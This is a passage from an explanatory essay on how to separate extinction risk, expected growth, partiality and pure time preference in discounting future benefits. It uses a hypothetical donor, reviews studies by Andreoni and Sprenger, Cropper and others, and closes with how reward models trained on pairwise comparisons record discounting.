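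If the donor shares Stern's view and has no other doubts, the risk of extinction accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of her 4% yearly discount rate. If she instead thinks the true yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, she should put humanity's chance of surviving at 64% over 100 years and 31% over 500, which implies average yearly discount rates of 0.45% and 0.24%. As in Sozou's argument, her rate falls with the horizon, and here the whole decline comes from her uncertainty about the risk of extinction.

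### Measuring the doubt and taking it out

To separate doubt from time preference, an experimenter can ask the donor what she believes, change those beliefs, and see whether her choices change by the right amount. Measuring beliefs alone isn't enough to test Sozou's account in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*. The account assumes that people's probability of receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and that they value the reward at its expected value, which leaves no room for impatience. A survey of beliefs can test the first assumption, but testing the second requires choices as well.

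Suppose the donor says there is a 78% chance that the fund and the household will both exist in 50 years, and that she would give up £100 now only for a gift of at least £739 then. The experimenter then asks her again, telling her to assume that both will survive. If she had scaled down the later gift's value by the 78% chance of survival, she should now need only 0.78 × £739, or about £575.

The experimenter then asks what probability she really had in mind. If she says 90%, the prediction becomes £575/0.90, or about £640, and her answer can be compared with that:

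| Her answer after the stipulation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| £739 | The doubt she reports did not affect her original choice |
| About £640 | Doubt lowered the value of the gift in proportion; with full belief she would need £575 |
| Well below £640 | She gives extra weight to near-certainty, or the stipulation changed another belief |

Researchers should ask participants for a numerical probability that they will be paid. To make their payments credible, Andreoni and Sprenger sent personal cheques to students' locked campus mailboxes and gave each student a business card to use if a payment didn't arrive. In a companion survey, all 80 respondents said they believed they would be paid. But someone who is 99% sure might also say yes, and over short delays even that much doubt has a large effect on the apparent discount rate. One extra percentage point of doubt about a payment four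 weeks later looks like a discount rate of about 13% a year.

An experimenter can check for the certainty effect by repeating the original choice, but using a coin toss to give whichever gift the donor picks only a 50% chance of going ahead. Under expected utility, the coin halves the value of both gifts, so she should still need £739. If she now needs only £665, the later gift lost about 10% of its value in the original choice because the immediate gift was certain and the later one wasn't. The same toss should apply to both gifts, so that the donor has no reason to spread her risks.

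With the hazard removed, the donor who needs £575 still has a yearly rate of 3.5%, which must come from the other three components.

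## Separating expected growth from time preference

Under Reading B, 2.1 points of the donor's remaining 3.5% come from her expectation that people will be richer in 50 years. To separate this growth effect from time preference, a learner needs figures for how much richer she expects the recipients to be and how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer.

### The value of an extra pound to someone richer

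With the usual utility function, an extra pound is worth c^(−η) to a household that consumes c. If the later household consumes G times as much as today's, the value of an extra pound to it, relative to today's household, is

M = (Gc)^(−η) / c^(−η) = G^(−η)

The starting level c cancels, so only the ratio between the two households matters. With an elasticity η of 1.5, an extra unit for a household twice as rich gets a weight of 2^(−1.5) ≈ 0.35. An extra £100 for the richer household therefore does about as much good as £35 for today's household.

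The donor's choices reveal at most the product of η and the growth rate g, which isn't enough to predict how she will respond to news. Suppose one donor has an η of 1 and expects growth of 2.1% a year, while another has an η of 3 and expects 0.7%. Both have a growth effect of 2.1%. If both then accept a forecast of 1.4%, the first donor's growth effect falls to 1.4%, so an extra pound in 50 years keeps half its weight. The second donor's rises to 4.2%, and the pound keeps only 12%.

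Uncertainty about growth also affects the size of the growth effect. If the donor thinks that consumption is equally likely to double or to stay the same, she should average the two weights, 0.35 and 1, to get 0.68. A learner that used her average forecast, a rise of 50%, would get a weight of 1.5^(−1.5) = 0.54 and put the growth effect at 1.2% a year instead of 0.8%. The poorer future counts for more because an extra pound does more good there.

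An experimenter can find η by varying the stated growth rate. Under Reading B, with survival guaranteed, the donor's discount rate is 1.4% if recipients will be no richer and 3.5% if growth is 1.4%. Dividing the 2.1-point increase in her discount rate by the 1.4-point increase in growth gives her η, 1.5. *Cross Elasticities in Dual Discounting* (Disque, Drupp and Groom, 2025) describes a planned experiment of this kind. Each participant will see randomly drawn rates of growth or decline, between 0.1% and 5%, and choose between benefits 20 years apart. A regression of the resulting discount rates on the growth rates gives η as the slope. Disque and colleagues interpret the intercept, the discount rate at zero growth, as pure time preference. That would be a mistake for the donor in Reading B, whose intercept of 1.4% is all partiality.

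### Measuring curvature with people's own money

Most experiments on curvature have instead aimed to correct the discount rates that people reveal when they choose between payments to themselves. Experimenters who ignore curvature overestimate people's impatience, because doubling a payment less than doubles its usefulness. Someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $150 in a year has a yearly discount rate of 50% if utility is linear. If η is 0.5, utility follows the square root of the payment, so $150 is worth only 1.22 times as much as $100, and her rate is 22%.

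*Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2008) addressed this by giving adults in Denmark two kinds of task. In one, people chose between safer and riskier gambles, and the point where they switched showed how curved their utility was (η). In the other, they chose between earlier and later payments. Fitting both sets of choices together gave an η of 0.74 and lowered the estimated discount rate from 25% to 10% a year.

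Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, got curvature from choices over time alone. They had 97 students in San Diego divide tokens between two dates, as in their risk experiment, 45 times with different delays and exchange rates. If R is the number of later dollars a student gets for each earlier dollar she gives up, k is the delay in days and γ is her daily discount factor, her best division is

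earlier payment / later payment = (γ^k × R)^(−1/η)

Suppose her yearly discount rate is 30%, the delay is 70 days and R is 1.11. She would then make the earlier payment 93% as large as the later one if η is 0.74, but only half as large if η is 0.08. The more sharply she shifts her tokens when the exchange rate changes, the closer to linear her utility must be. Once that curvature is known, her response to delay gives her discount factor.

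The students' utility was nearly linear. The main estimates were an η of 0.08 and a discount rate of 30% a year, and 36 of the 97 students never split their tokens. The same students also took the gambles and made the ordinary choices between dated payments, so Andreoni and Sprenger could compare the two methods directly.

| Participants and method | Yearly rate ignoring curvature | Yearly rate allowing for curvature | Estimated η |
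|---|---|---|---|
| Danish adults, gambles and dated payments (Andersen and colleagues) | 25% | 10% | 0.74 |
| San Diego students, gambles and dated payments (Andreoni and Sprenger) | 137% | 33% | 0.49 |
| The same students, divided tokens | – | 30% | 0.08 |

Correcting for curvature measured with gambles seems to work for the students on average, lowering their discount rate from an implausible 137% to about the rate from the token task. But across individuals, the correlation between curvature in the gambles and curvature in the token task was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The students with more curvature in the gambles also weren't the ones whose rates most needed correcting. This supports an old objection to the method, that how much someone dislikes risk may be separate from how much she dislikes uneven consumption over time.

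If total utility is a simple sum of the utilities at each date, the two kinds of curvature have to match, because the same function determines choices about both gambles and saving. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues themselves later rejected the simple sum. Their participants disliked gambles in which good outcomes at one date came with good outcomes at another, which a simple sum can't explain.

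The token estimates depend on how much other money the experimenter assumes the students are spending. When Andreoni and Sprenger assumed background spending of $7.05 a day (the average the students reported) instead of zero, η rose from 0.10 to 0.29 and the discount rate fell from 37% to 25%. This sensitivity is a problem for using the estimates to calculate the growth effect, which is entirely about changes in background spending.

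### Cancelling utility out

Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility*, avoid the need to estimate curvature. Their "direct method" offers the same weekly payment over two different stretches of time. Suppose a person is indifferent between an extra $10 a week in weeks 1 to 30 and an extra $10 a week in weeks 31 to 65. If d(j) is her discount weight for week j and U is her utility, then

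U($10) × [d(1) + … + d(30)] = U($10) × [d(31) + … + d(65)]

U($10) appears on both sides and cancels, so the first 30 weeks have the same total weight as the next 35, whatever the shape of her utility function. The experimenter can trace out the whole discount function by splitting each stretch again.

Attema and colleagues tried this on 104 students in Rotterdam and analysed the answers of 97. On average, the students placed the halfway point of a year of payments at 24.5 weeks instead of 26. The same students did a version of the older procedure, with 20 gambles to measure their utility, and both methods gave a discount rate of 35% a year. The direct method needed far fewer questions, but it assumes that the value of a payment in one week doesn't depend on the payments in other weeks. The students' answers passed one test of this assumption and failed another, though most individual violations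 were small.

The direct method would not remove the growth effect from the donor's choices, because the cancellation works only if $10 brings the same utility in every week. If the recipient is going to be richer, an extra $10 brings her less utility later on, and the two sides no longer share a common factor. The weights d(j) then include the growth effect along with time preference. Over one year of a student's life this makes little difference, unless she is about to start a job. Over 50 years, the method would measure the donor's total discount rate well, but the learner still couldn't separate time preference from expected growth.

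None of these experiments measured quite the η a donor needs, either. Economists use the same symbol for dislike of risk, of uneven consumption over one's own life, and of inequality between people. The donor is comparing today's households with richer ones in the future, so she needs the η for inequality. If she had the η of 0.08 from the token task, a doubling of consumption would reduce the weight she puts on an extra pound by only 5%. With the Danish 0.74 it would fall by 40%, and with 1.5 by 65%.

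### When choices over money reveal an interest rate

A more basic problem with inferring time preference from payments is that people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. Suppose someone can borrow at 8% and an experimenter offers her $100 now or $115 in a year. However impatient she is, she should take the $115, borrow $100 to spend today, repay $108 and keep the other $7. Her choice depends on her borrowing rate rather than her patience. If she can't borrow and her rent is due, she may take the $100 because she is short of cash, even if she is patient.

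If the donor can invest at 4% a year, compounded continuously, £100 becomes £739 after 50 years. Even if she would much prefer to help people in the future, she should turn down any later gift below £739, because she could take the £100 and invest it to produce a larger one. Her indifference at £739 would then show only that her own discount rate is at most 4%, and it could be zero. The experimenter can rule out this option by requiring the recipients to spend each gift in the year it arrives.

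In practice, people don't seem to reason this carefully. Andreoni and Sprenger cite an experiment in which explaining outside interest rates made participants only slightly more patient, and a study that found little relation between people's credit limits and their answers. Discount rates of 30% or more are also hard to explain as returns on savings. People may not be discounting at all in the economist's sense. Ericson, White and colleagues found in *Money Earlier or Later?* that simple rules of thumb, which weigh the absolute and percentage differences between the two sums and between the two dates, predicted new choices better than exponential or hyperbolic discounting.

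*Measuring Time Preferences* recommends studying things that people consume when they get them, such as a spoonful of ice cream now or two spoonfuls later, with all other consumption held fixed. Reddinger used counting tasks for the same reason, since work can't be saved the way money can. Yet more than 60% of the 222 papers the review surveyed used money. For present purposes, ice cream and counting tasks also have drawbacks. They still require an assumption about the curvature of utility, because the second spoonful may be less enjoyable than the first, and they concern a person's own pleasures over days or weeks.

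Bommier and Lanz define the discount factor as the rate at which someone trades consumption between two dates when she has the same amount at both. Under this definition, the ideal comparison for the donor is between a household today and a later household that is no richer. An experimenter can stipulate such a later household even if no real choice will ever involve one.

### Asking experts for each component

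Another approach is to ask people for the components one by one. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) did this in *Discounting disentangled*, a survey of economists who had published on the subject. They asked for global values of pure time preference, the elasticity η and growth over more than 100 years, and separately for the discount rate each economist would recommend for public projects. Of the 627 people they contacted, 185 gave numbers. Nesje and colleagues used these answers for their comparison with philosophers.

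| | Economists, median | Economists, mean | Economists, range | Philosophers, median | Philosophers, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 to 8% | 0 | 0.9% |
| Elasticity η | 1.0 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| Yearly growth | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% | similar | similar |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0 to 10% | 2.4% | 2.3% |

Only 10 to 14 philosophers answered each of these questions, so their figures are rough. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) uses a median pure time preference of 0.075% for the ten philosophers who gave both a pure time preference and an elasticity. The paper puts each group's median values into a model of the climate and the economy. In the model, a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 does $219 of damage with the philosophers'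 values and $227 with the economists'.

The donor's two readings also appear among real people. At 1.6% growth, the philosophers' medians give a discount rate of 0.075% + 1.25 × 1.6%, or about 2.1%, and the economists' medians give 0.5% + 1 × 1.6%, which is also 2.1%. If growth stopped, the philosophers' rate would fall to 0.075% and the economists' to 0.5%. A benefit 100 years away would then keep 93% of its weight at the philosophers' rate and 61% at the economists'.

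The survey's most useful result for a preference learner is that the experts' components do not add up to the discount rates they recommend. Drupp and colleagues calculated δ + ηg, the simple Ramsey rule, from each economist's answers. The result averaged 3.5%, while the average recommended rate was 2.3%, and the two numbers matched for only 36 people. Nesje and colleagues found a match for 22% of the philosophers, about the same share. Among the economists, each extra percentage point of pure time preference added about a third of a point to the recommended rate, and each extra point of growth effect added only 0.15, whereas the rule implies a full point for both.

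Many of the economists had reasons for this. Some adjusted for uncertain growth, which lowers the rate to

δ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

where σ measures how much growth varies from year to year. The adjustment is usually small. With an η of 1.5 and a σ of 3.6%, a standard estimate, it takes off about a quarter of a point. Drupp and colleagues could reconcile only seven economists' answers this way, and the typical economist whose recommendation was below the Ramsey rate would have needed a σ of about 10%. Others wanted rates that decline over time, or expected nature to become scarcer and more valuable. Economists who recommended more than the Ramsey rate often argued that public projects should earn at least what the money could earn elsewhere. Some people in both groups rejected the whole framework of adding up discounted wellbeing.

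A learner that asked for the components and added them up would therefore put the average economist's discount rate at 3.5% a year, when the average recommendation was 2.3%. A benefit 100 years away keeps 3% of its weight at the first rate and 10% at the second. Group medians hide this gap. The median components give 0.5% plus 1 times 1.6%, or 2.1%, which is close to the median recommendation of 2%, but the median of the economists' individual Ramsey rates was 3%. The learner needs each person's total as well as her components, and should treat any gap between them as a sign that something is missing from its list. The economists were also making recommendations to a government, and they knew the formula. There is less reason to expect the donor's answers to add up, since she may never have thought about η.

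### When the benefit is lives saved

The growth effect is different if the donor is choosing between saving lives now and later, because being richer makes an extra pound less valuable to someone but doesn't make saving her life less valuable to her. British government guidance has applied this reasoning to health benefits, discounting them at 1.5% instead of 3.5% by leaving out the 2% for growth.

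This gives the learner another way to separate the components. Under Reading B, removing the growth effect from the donor's 4% rate leaves 1.9% for lives, so saving 100 people now is worth as much to her as saving 259 in 50 years. Under Reading A, her rate for lives stays at 4%, and the equivalent number is 739. The comparison works only if her other reasons for discounting are the same for lives as for money. Disque and colleagues cite some evidence that pure time preference differs between kinds of benefit, and they plan to test this for consumption and the environment.

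Growth could even raise the value of lives saved later, because richer people may have better lives. Suppose η is 1.5 and a year of life today is worth four times that year's consumption. With the usual utility function, a year of life at twice the consumption brings about 15% more wellbeing, which lowers the yearly discount rate by roughly 0.3 percentage points. A donor who thinks every life counts the same would leave out this adjustment. If she values lives in money, however, she has to account for richer people paying more to reduce their risk of death. Giving a future life today's price and then discounting it at the full rate for money would reduce its value because of growth, even though growth doesn't make the life less valuable.

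Expected medical progress works in the other direction. The donor may suspect that by the time a programme saves anyone, doctors will have another way to save the same people. If she puts the chance of that at 30%, she will want the programme to save 370 people in 50 years, not 259. A learner that doesn't account for her suspicion would infer a rate of 2.6% and attribute the extra 0.7 points to impatience or indifference. Her doubt resembles a hazard, but it concerns whether the programme will still be needed, not whether the people will exist. An experimenter who guarantees that future people will exist therefore also has to state that they will die unless this programme saves them.

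## Separating partiality from time preference

Under Reading B, the donor still discounts at 1.4% a year when she knows that the recipients will exist and be no richer than people today, and all of this discounting is due to partiality. Partiality is harder to remove than a hazard or growth effect, because changing the date of a benefit also changes who gets it. In 50 years, most households in the donor's town will consist of people she has never met, and in 200 years everyone she has met will be dead. Later recipients will also be less closely related to her, and probably less like her in what they believe and how they live.

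Kinship alone can look exactly like a constant discount rate. A person shares half her genes with a child and a quarter with a grandchild, and the share keeps halving with each generation. If the donor cares about her descendants in proportion to this share, and generations are 25 years apart, then the weight on a descendant born t years after her child is

K(t) = 0.5^(t/25) = e^(−0.028t)

Her choices would imply a discount rate of 2.8% a year even if she had no pure time preference.

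### Time as a kind of distance

Schelling (1995), in *Intergenerational discounting*, argues that time preference has little to do with policies for future generations. People who postpone their own consumption may be impatient for it, but those who pay to limit climate change give up consumption so that other people can have more, which is a form of redistribution. People often prefer to help those who are closer to them in geography, culture or kinship, and Schelling suggests that time may be another measure of distance. He proposes calling the lower weight on later people "depreciation".

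In *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, Schelling (2000) compares cutting greenhouse gases to foreign aid, because rich countries would pay for at least the first 50 years and the benefits would go to countries that are poor today. The comparison suggests measuring one kind of partiality separately from time preference, by asking how much people will give up today to help strangers abroad today.

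Voorintholt's *Discounting Beyond Death* quotes Schelling as saying he had no preference between helping strangers in 2100 and in 2150. But Schelling could imagine preferring to help people in 2025 over people in 2075, because his children and grandchildren would be alive in 2025, and by 2075 his genes would be "spread thinner".

On this view, discounting should stop once all the recipients are strangers. Pure time preference at a constant rate continues indefinitely. At 1.4% a year, a benefit in 2150 gets half the weight of the same benefit in 2100. Comparing two distant dates can therefore separate the two motives, but only if partiality levels off. In Reading B, partiality falls by 1.4% a year forever, so no comparison of dates could distinguish it from pure time preference.

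Concern for later generations may not level off. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* describes distant future generations as in a sense the ultimate outgroup, because they are complete strangers who can neither return a favour nor take revenge, and predicts that altruism falls with distance in time. A survey that varied only the date could confirm this prediction without showing whether people were responding to the delay itself or to the recipients being strangers.

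### Lives saved now and lives saved later

The same problem affects the best-known evidence on how people value future lives. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked Americans to choose between two pollution programmes that cost the same. In one version, one programme would save 100 people from dying this year and the other would save 200 people from dying in 25 years. A follow-up question made the rejected programme relatively more attractive, usually by changing the number of future lives saved.

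They interviewed about 1,000 households in Maryland, 564 in the Washington, D.C. area and 1,000 across the country. The table shows how many future lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today.

| Years ahead | Sample | Answers analysed | Future lives equal to one today | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | National | 475 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | National | 480 | 3 | 11.2% |
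| 25 | Maryland | 462 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | Washington | 528 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | Maryland | 442 | 44 | 3.8% |

The medians don't show how much respondents disagreed. Forty-seven percent would rather save 100 people today than 7,000 in 100 years, while about 10% at each horizon preferred the future programme even when it saved fewer people.

Between 50 and 100 years, the number of future lives required goes up by a factor of four, which implies a rate of 2.8% a year over that period. This happens to be the rate that genetic kinship would produce, but a 2.8% hazard or a 2.8% pure time preference would fit just as well. (The two figures also come from different samples.)

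Respondents' reasons show that several components contributed to their choices. In the Washington sample, 32% of those who always chose to save lives now said that one should live day by day, and 31% said that technology would provide other ways to save people later. Another 15% said that the future was uncertain, and 6.5% said that the life they saved might be their own or a relative's. Only the "day by day" answer resembles pure time preference, and it could equally mean that respondents wanted to deal with today's problems first.

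Cropper and colleagues also asked whether people discounted future lives out of self-interest or because they felt less kinship with anonymous people in the future. The evidence on self-interest is mixed. The 40% of respondents in the national survey who said they had considered the effect on themselves or their families weren't significantly more likely than others to choose the present programme. But older respondents had higher discount rates, by about 0.7 percentage points for each ten years of age at horizons of 25 years or more. Having children under 18 at home added about 1.5 points at those horizons but had no clear effect at 5 or 10 years. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children, which would be partiality.

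These comparisons can only detect partiality that differs between respondents. If everyone feels less kinship with future strangers, everyone's discount rate is higher, just as it would be with pure time preference.

### How the question changes the answer

In 2003 Shane Frederick showed that people's apparent concern for future generations depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. He gave 401 people different versions of a survey about saving lives now or in the future. *How to measure time preferences* (Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) lists his seven formats as choice, matching, rating, "total", "sequence", "equity" and "context". Matching, in which respondents supply the number that makes two programmes equally good, implied lower discount rates than choice, and many formats showed no preference for present generations over future ones.

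Frederick's explanation is that each format brings some considerations to mind and suppresses others. People who have to choose between fewer lives now and more lives later may infer that they are supposed to discount, since otherwise there would be no reason to ask. The question can also make them doubt that a programme will still work in 100 years. Matching doesn't suggest a number, but its results depend on whether people have to supply the present or the future amount. When Frederick and Daniel Read asked what amount in 30 years would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, or 15% a year. When they asked what amount today would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median was $50, or 2.3% a year.

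Rating draws less attention to time, because each person can judge a single outcome on its own. In a 1988 study by George Loewenstein, students were willing to pay about the same for a $100 restaurant certificate whether it was valid immediately or only after six months. But students asked to price a change of date would pay $10 to use it six months earlier and wanted $23 to accept a six-month delay.

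In *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020) say that Frederick's "sequence" and "equity" formats used series of lives saved over time. Seeing all the dates side by side makes equal treatment an obvious option. Guyse and colleagues had 101 students rate different ways of saving 24 lives "for sure" over three years: all in the first year, all in the last, or eight each year. Someone who discounts should rate saving everyone in the first year highest, but the students tended to prefer an even spread.

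People also spread things evenly when only their own lives are involved, so fairness between generations can't be the whole explanation. In *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, Frederick and Loewenstein (2008) asked 100 people waiting for jury duty to distribute 30 films, 30 massages and 30 headaches over eight years. About half the answers spread the items evenly, and the rest were split equally between placing more early and placing more late. A single time preference should make the same people take massages early and put off headaches, but the two allocations were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Frederick and Loewenstein suspect that many people just follow a rule of dividing equally.

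Frederick's 2003 result therefore has two possible readings. People may give future strangers full weight, in which case the high discount rates in choice tasks come from doubt and from the question itself. Or they may give future strangers less weight but follow an equality rule when the question brings it to mind. *Do people favour policies that protect future generations* reports a British survey of nearly 10,000 people, who chose among three policies that divided benefits differently among their own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. Only a minority chose the policy that was best for their own generation, which fits either reading.

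Hardisty and colleagues found that choice tasks predicted smoking and credit card debt better than matching did, so the answers to choice tasks aren't just an artefact. But smoking and debt affect the person herself, so this doesn't show which format best measures concern for people in 100 years. A learner should at least use the same format throughout. If it used choice tasks for strangers and allocation tasks for relatives, the difference between formats could look like partiality.

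### Varying the date and the relationship separately

An experimenter can separate partiality from time preference by varying the date and then the relationship, one at a time.

Studies of people's own health are an example of the first half. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* reports that 124 of 150 respondents gave less value to later years of their own lives. But in *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y with time trade-off*, where people valued health both for themselves as adults and for a child, the median respondent hardly discounted. The most common preference from both perspectives was for better health later.

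Psychologists who study "social discounting" do the second half. In experiments by Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin, people imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them and choose between money for themselves and money for the person at a given position on the list. The value of the other person's money falls hyperbolically:

weight = 1/(1 + sN)

where N is the person's position and s measures how steeply concern falls. If s is 0.05, the twentieth person on the list gets half the weight the chooser gives herself. There is no delay, so pure time preference can't contribute. The formula has the same shape as hyperbolic time discounting, so if later recipients are also further down the list, partiality can produce a hyperbolic curve over time.

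Voorintholt varied both the date and the relationship. She asked 138 Dutch adults, mostly her own acquaintances, to divide 100 lottery tickets among five future generations spaced 25 years apart. Each ticket gave a generation a 1% chance of a standard of living at least as high as the respondent's own. Respondents did this once for their own descendants and once for generations in general. Since the tickets determined the whole standard of living, expected growth should have had little effect. The table converts her median results into the share of weight that remains from one generation to the next.

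| Step | Own descendants, weight kept | Yearly rate | Generations in general, weight kept | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to second generation | 67% | 1.6% | 75% | 1.1% |
| Second to third | 50% | 2.8% | 67% | 1.6% |
| Third to fourth | 71% | 1.4% | 100% | 0 |
| Fourth to fifth | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The dates are the same in both halves of the table, so a pure time preference that depends only on the date can't explain why the rates differ. The steepest drop for descendants is from grandchildren to great-grandchildren, as one would expect if people care most about relatives they may live to meet. The zeros in the last two rows fit Schelling's claim that discounting stops among strangers, and would put the median person's constant pure time preference at zero.

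But those zeros are weak evidence. Voorintholt could calculate a rate only for people who gave at least one ticket to the earlier generation in each pair. For the last step, that left 67 people for descendants and 80 for generations in general. The median respondent gave no tickets to the fourth and fifth generations of descendants, so the rates for the last step leave out the people who discounted most. Respondents also never had to choose between a descendant and a stranger, so the survey doesn't measure how much more they cared about their own grandchildren than about other people's.

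Another way to hold the date fixed is to compare generations that are alive at the same time. *"Future generations" are already here* (2012), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, points out that discounting by date also gives living people different weights. With a pure time preference of 3% and 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 gets about twice the weight of their children's and four times that of their grandchildren's.

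An experimenter could therefore offer a benefit in 2050 to people born in either 1980 or 2040, but the first group will be 70 and the second 10, and people care about age. The median respondent in the survey by Cropper and colleagues thought that saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving about seven 60-year-olds. Age is the date minus the year of birth, so an experimenter can't change only one of the three. Measuring people's preferences about age today doesn't solve the problem, because today's young people also belong to a later generation.

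### When the two effects interact

Even a complete set of answers may not split neatly into a time effect and a partiality effect. Suppose the donor gives these weights to the same benefit for four equally poor households, all certain to exist:

| Household | Now | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| In her own town | 1 | 0.5 |
| In a distant country | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If time and partiality had separate effects, they would multiply, and the household in the bottom right would get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but it gets 0.5. The top row implies a time preference of 1.4% a year, and the bottom row implies none.

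She gives the distant country in 50 years half the weight she gives her own town today. The learner attributes the whole drop to time if it changes the date before the place, and to partiality if it changes the place first. Averaging the two results gives a time preference of 0.7% a year, which is wrong for both rows.

The donor may have chosen these weights because she gives extra weight to people she could meet. If so, her town's residents in 50 years are as much strangers to her as people abroad, and keeping the town the same did not hold the relevant relationship fixed. Moving the future townspeople into a row for strangers makes the apparent time preference disappear. To estimate her time preference, the experimenter therefore has to know which relationships matter to her before designing the questions.

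Over longer periods, some of the cells are impossible to fill.

| Recipient | Can exist today | Can exist in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| The donor herself | Yes | No |
| Her child | Yes | No |
| Her descendant eight generations on | No | Yes |
| A stranger in a distant country | Yes | Yes |

The learner can measure the effect of 200 years only for the stranger. To apply the result to the donor or her family, it has to assume that time and relationship don't interact, and the cells that would test this assumption are missing. Even for the stranger, the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of time, because only a stranger living today is the donor's contemporary. Comparing strangers in 150 years with strangers in 200 years avoids this problem, but it can't measure how much less weight the donor gives people because they aren't her contemporaries.

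### What is left after removing the other components

Suppose the experimenter guarantees survival, equalizes incomes and chooses strangers at both dates, and the donor still wants £128 in 50 years for every £100 now. The remaining rate is 0.5% a year. Under the equation with four components, this is pure time preference, assuming that the list of components is complete and that the experimenter has fully removed the other three.

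The 0.5% could have other sources. The donor may only half believe the guarantee, or feel that strangers in 50 years will be more foreign to her than strangers today. She may think that each generation should look after itself, which is one way Cropper and colleagues interpret the answers of respondents who mentioned future technology. She may also have misjudged the effect of a long delay, as people did in the mirror tasks.

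A remainder of zero isn't conclusive either. Some respondents in the same survey chose to save fewer people in the future over more people today because they felt responsible for later generations. If this feeling raised the weight on later people by 1% a year, it would exactly offset a pure time preference of 1%.

Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues that people who discount future generations are most plausibly responding to social distance. Impatience seems to depend on the experience of waiting. Someone who prefers one biscuit now to two in ten hours might feel differently if she were going to be unconscious for those ten hours. Nobody waits for a benefit that arrives after her death, so impatience probably doesn't explain why people discount such benefits. Greene also considers it uncharitable to attribute an arbitrary preference to people when a more reasonable one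 would explain their choices. That is a sensible starting assumption, but people can have arbitrary preferences, so we still need to measure which preference explains their choices.

The experimental support is limited. In a 2008 study by Eugene Caruso and colleagues, people thought future work deserved more pay than past work when they imagined doing it themselves, but not when they imagined someone else doing it. This suggests that attitudes to time are weaker when people consider someone else's situation. But the study compared the past with the future, not the near future with the distant future, and later research on choices for other people has found mixed results.

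Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, separates discounting one's own future wellbeing from discounting the wellbeing of others who will be alive later. The first seems the clearest case of pure time preference if a person's present and later selves count as the same beneficiary. *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* discusses a philosophical view on which they are as separate as two different people. On that view, keeping the person the same doesn't hold the relationship between chooser and beneficiary fixed, and the 124 people who gave less value to later years of their own lives may have been partial to their present selves.

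## What reward models trained on comparisons can record

Someone measuring discounting can ask about recipients who are no richer than people today, or who are certain to exist. The developers of a reward model only need to predict people's choices, so they train on whatever comparisons help with that. If some comparisons involve benefits at different dates, the model will learn something about how people discount, but it stores this as one score per outcome.

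### One score for each dated outcome

In units of £50, the donor's £100 today scores 2.00. Her £500 in 50 years scores 500 × 0.135 / 50 = 1.35. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference of 0.65 into a 66% chance that she takes the £100. The discount factor of 0.135 is the product of all four components, so the score doesn't show how much each one contributes.

Training can't distinguish Reading A, in which all the discounting is pure time preference, from Reading B, in which none of it is. Developers adjust the scores to minimize a loss, the average of −log P over the choices people made, where P is the probability the model gave to each choice. If the donor takes the £100 in 66% of cases, the lowest possible loss on this pair is 0.64, and both readings produce it. Their losses are also equal on every other pair that differs only in size and date.

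Comparisons can distinguish the two readings if they also vary how rich the later household is. Reward models score text, so developers can describe that household as no richer than today's. Under Reading A, the later gift still scores 1.35 and the donor's choices stay the same. Under Reading B, the growth effect no longer cuts the gift's value to 35%, so its score rises to 3.87 and she takes the £100 only 13% of the time. If Reading B is true, a model that follows Reading A has a loss of 0.98 on this pair, compared with 0.39 for one that follows Reading B. A reward model can therefore record a component as a difference between two scores if people have compared outcomes that differ in that respect.

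To find the weight on a future pound, a learner has to find the later sum that scores the same as £100 now, which is £739 for the donor. The scores are not discount weights, because adding 10 to both of the donor's original scores changes their ratio from 0.68 to 0.95 without changing any prediction.

All of this assumes that people's choices fit the formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that choices fit only if their odds multiply. If people choose A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, they must choose A over C at 6 to 1. One person who follows the softmax rule meets this condition, but a mixture of people usually doesn't. Training then finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the observed choices on average, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

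### Pooling people who discount at different rates

Reward models normally learn from many people at once. Suppose half of them discount at a constant 1% a year and the other half at a constant 7%. The table shows the average of their discount weights.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 4.0% |
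| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.030 | 0.318 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% |

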